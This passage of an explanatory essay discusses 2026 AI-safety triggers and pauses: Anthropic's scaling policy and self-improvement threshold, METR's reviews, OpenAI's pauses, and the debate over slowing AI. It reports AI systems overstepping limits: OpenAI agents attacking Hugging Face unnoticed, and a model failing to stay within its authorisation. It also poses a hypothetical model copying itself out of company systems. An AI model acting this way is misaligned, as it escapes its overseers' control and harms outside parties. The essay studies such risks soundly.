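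Allowing 2.5 months for measurement is realistic, since METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. A company can usually save more time on the response, by building and rehearsing it before the trigger is met.

The growth rate is the riskiest input because it can change after the trigger has fired. If the doubling time falls from four months to two as soon as the measure passes 23, the measure reaches 100 in just over four months, and the response comes more than four months too late. If the doubling time rises to a year instead, the response is ready 17 months early. A company that expects AI to speed up its own development should therefore allow a bigger margin than past growth suggests, and accept that it may well act early.

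Another way to deal with the lag is to base the threshold on a forecast instead of a measurement. Anthropic has done this after several years of changing its policy.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to July 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards for their level. Mengesha notes that the company later allowed itself to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

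Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, Anthropic began publishing regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals.

One of those goals was for Anthropic to find ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal on 6 October 2026 using an automated system, ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027. Outsiders can check a goal like this more easily than a promise to pause. But the goal has a date and no condition, so the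 deadline doesn't get earlier if models improve faster than expected.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May. Based partly on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which change before the results do.

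The July 2026 version of the policy covers a speed-up short of full automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate.

The doubling counts only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so the conditions can be met before it shows up in results.

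### Has Anthropic crossed the line?

Anthropic's position changed several times within four months. The table draws mainly on Zinner's comparison of the company's share-offering filings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the private version of the August report.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Leading indicators show acceleration of less than two times |
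| August | Private Risk Report | Central estimate just under two, with more than two "plausible" |
| 26 October | First public filing | Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold seems already crossed |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
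| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Cotra based her reading on the policy and on METR's November assessment. Toby Ord disputes METR's finding that the pace of progress had about doubled. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) reports, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration in test scores to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied more on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Both points seem fair, so outsiders can't be confident that the pace has doubled.

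It is no easier to tell whether Anthropic had already crossed the line by 15 July, which METR found plausible. Zinner adds that METR got a figure of 1.97 from the private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". The public phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but the measurement was too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

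On 10 November Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The previous day's system card covers only one model, so it can also be right. Relying on a forecast reduces the lag but makes the claim harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that its redactions from METR's report included forecasts for future models. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

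A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk like this, and perhaps commercial reasons to sound advanced. But the determination committed Anthropic to more security work and reversed its August position. The determination is better evidence of what Anthropic's staff expect than of what has already happened.

### What the threshold obliges the company to do

Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. According to Zinner's summary of the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. 80,000 Hours describes the security goal as stopping the world's best-resourced hackers. The policy also contains stricter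 recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The July threshold has a reasonably clear measure and level, but the other parts of the trigger are much weaker. Anthropic does the monitoring itself, although it has let METR look at its data. It can also change the actions it has planned, and on 10 November it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

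On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced several measures that he presented as voluntary steps towards legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) lists the main ones. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. It had moved staff to that work, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

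The measure closest to a trigger is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei recommends a law requiring 60 to 90 days. For now, Anthropic's rule seems to serve more as practice than as protection, because an assessment that took as long as METR's 11 weeks would finish nine weeks after the wait ended. A wait of 60 to 90 days could cover most or all of such an assessment.

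Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines a runaway process of self-improvement that takes six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

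### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, but only some of the pauses resembled responses to a trigger fixed in advance. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of its safety framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. This is close to how an if-then commitment should work, because OpenAI acted on the possibility without waiting for confirmation.

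OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a two-week halt to some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice the attack as it happened. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the agents attacked from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. An 11-day halt in September came after a network error gave a model in training access to the internet.

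OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These cases are decent evidence that a leading company can stop for days or weeks, even at some commercial cost, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for the six months or more that a serious problem might need.

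### The case for gaining time and the objections

In September, Amodei called for companies to admit outside evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small if developers go slowly enough to make those choices.

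The AI Futures Project thinks this requires far more time. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help with the research. He expects it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very low, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. So he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown like the one in the project's *AI 2040: Plan A*.

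If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, his fallback (Plan B) is to resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. The plan has no deadline and no one assigned to judge whether the talks have failed. Negotiators could disagree about that for years, and whether the pause continued would depend on who won the argument.

Competition is the most common objection to slowing down. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks the benefits are great and safe development is possible, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), answers that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In his view, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how Anthropic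 would find out if it weren't. To serve as a trigger, the promise to stop would need to specify what evidence would lead Anthropic to do so.

President Trump opposes restraint more broadly. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. His position amounts to keeping the override without the thresholds. That would allow a quick response to a surprise, but it depends on one person recognising the danger in time.

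Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the call for a slowdown. His company earns most of its revenue from chips for AI data centres and would lose a great deal if AI development slowed, which is a reason to examine his judgement carefully but not to dismiss it. Amodei's critics similarly suspect his motives, because rules that a rich company can afford may keep smaller ones out.

**The loss from delaying AI** depends heavily on what people value. As an invented example, suppose AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a year's delay loses 1% of the value of a good outcome. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the year loses 10% of that value, for example because diseases go uncured, the delay must cut the risk by almost nine points. People who care mainly about the very long run will tend towards the 1% figure,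 since a year is a tiny part of the future they hope to protect.

Enforcement may be the most serious practical problem. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see when training begins. The company's October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. An outside evaluator could make that decision and check which jobs used the new model, but Amodei hasn't said that anyone will.

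Mowshowitz has the same worry about legislation. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals very little, and evaluators at the leading companies haven't had quite the access employees have. He still supports the proposals, so they probably deserve support, but a law would need to specify who audits the reports and what happens after a bad one.

### Why one company's trigger may fail

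A trigger adopted by only one company delays dangerous AI only until another company builds it. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead, roughly the upper end of the AI Futures Project's current estimate, and its trigger calls for a six-month pause. A rival that keeps working catches up after two months. The pause delays the most advanced AI by two months at most and leaves the more cautious company four months behind.

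That company's managers can foresee this when they write the policy. They may set the threshold high, reserve the right to waive it, or make it depend on what rivals do. Each choice is understandable, but if every developer may lower its safeguards once another has passed a threshold without those safeguards, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for all of them.

Mengesha describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone shares the benefit of restraint but the company that slows down bears most of the burden. He cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Each player became less sure that the others would contribute, and so had less reason to contribute. AI companies also disagree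 about where the danger begins and can't tell how their rivals would respond to it.

Amodei hopes that good practice will spread anyway. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Within days, OpenAI did match his commitment to embedded evaluators. But accepting an evaluator is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than losing six months of progress, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause.

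Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for a set of scenarios. Every plan would state a threshold, the action to take when it is met and the resources for that action. The authority running the register could then find gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to act, before a crisis. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act once their own threshold was met.

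The idea of setting triggers comes from other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about definitions in an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's systems and then fail to improve itself, and it isn't obvious which existing trigger should apply. The older regimes also had decades to learn from smaller failures.

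A register wouldn't force anybody to stop, and companies might file vague plans or keep the important ones private. Its main benefit is that it would give companies better reason to expect their rivals to pause too. Legislation could go further. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants a law under which a government agency would set the thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching safeguards. The law would apply to every developer at or near the frontier, which addresses the problem domestically but not with China. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. On the same day, OpenAI asked every leading developer to promise never to build superintelligence if that meant losing control of it, but gave no threshold, date or enforcement body.
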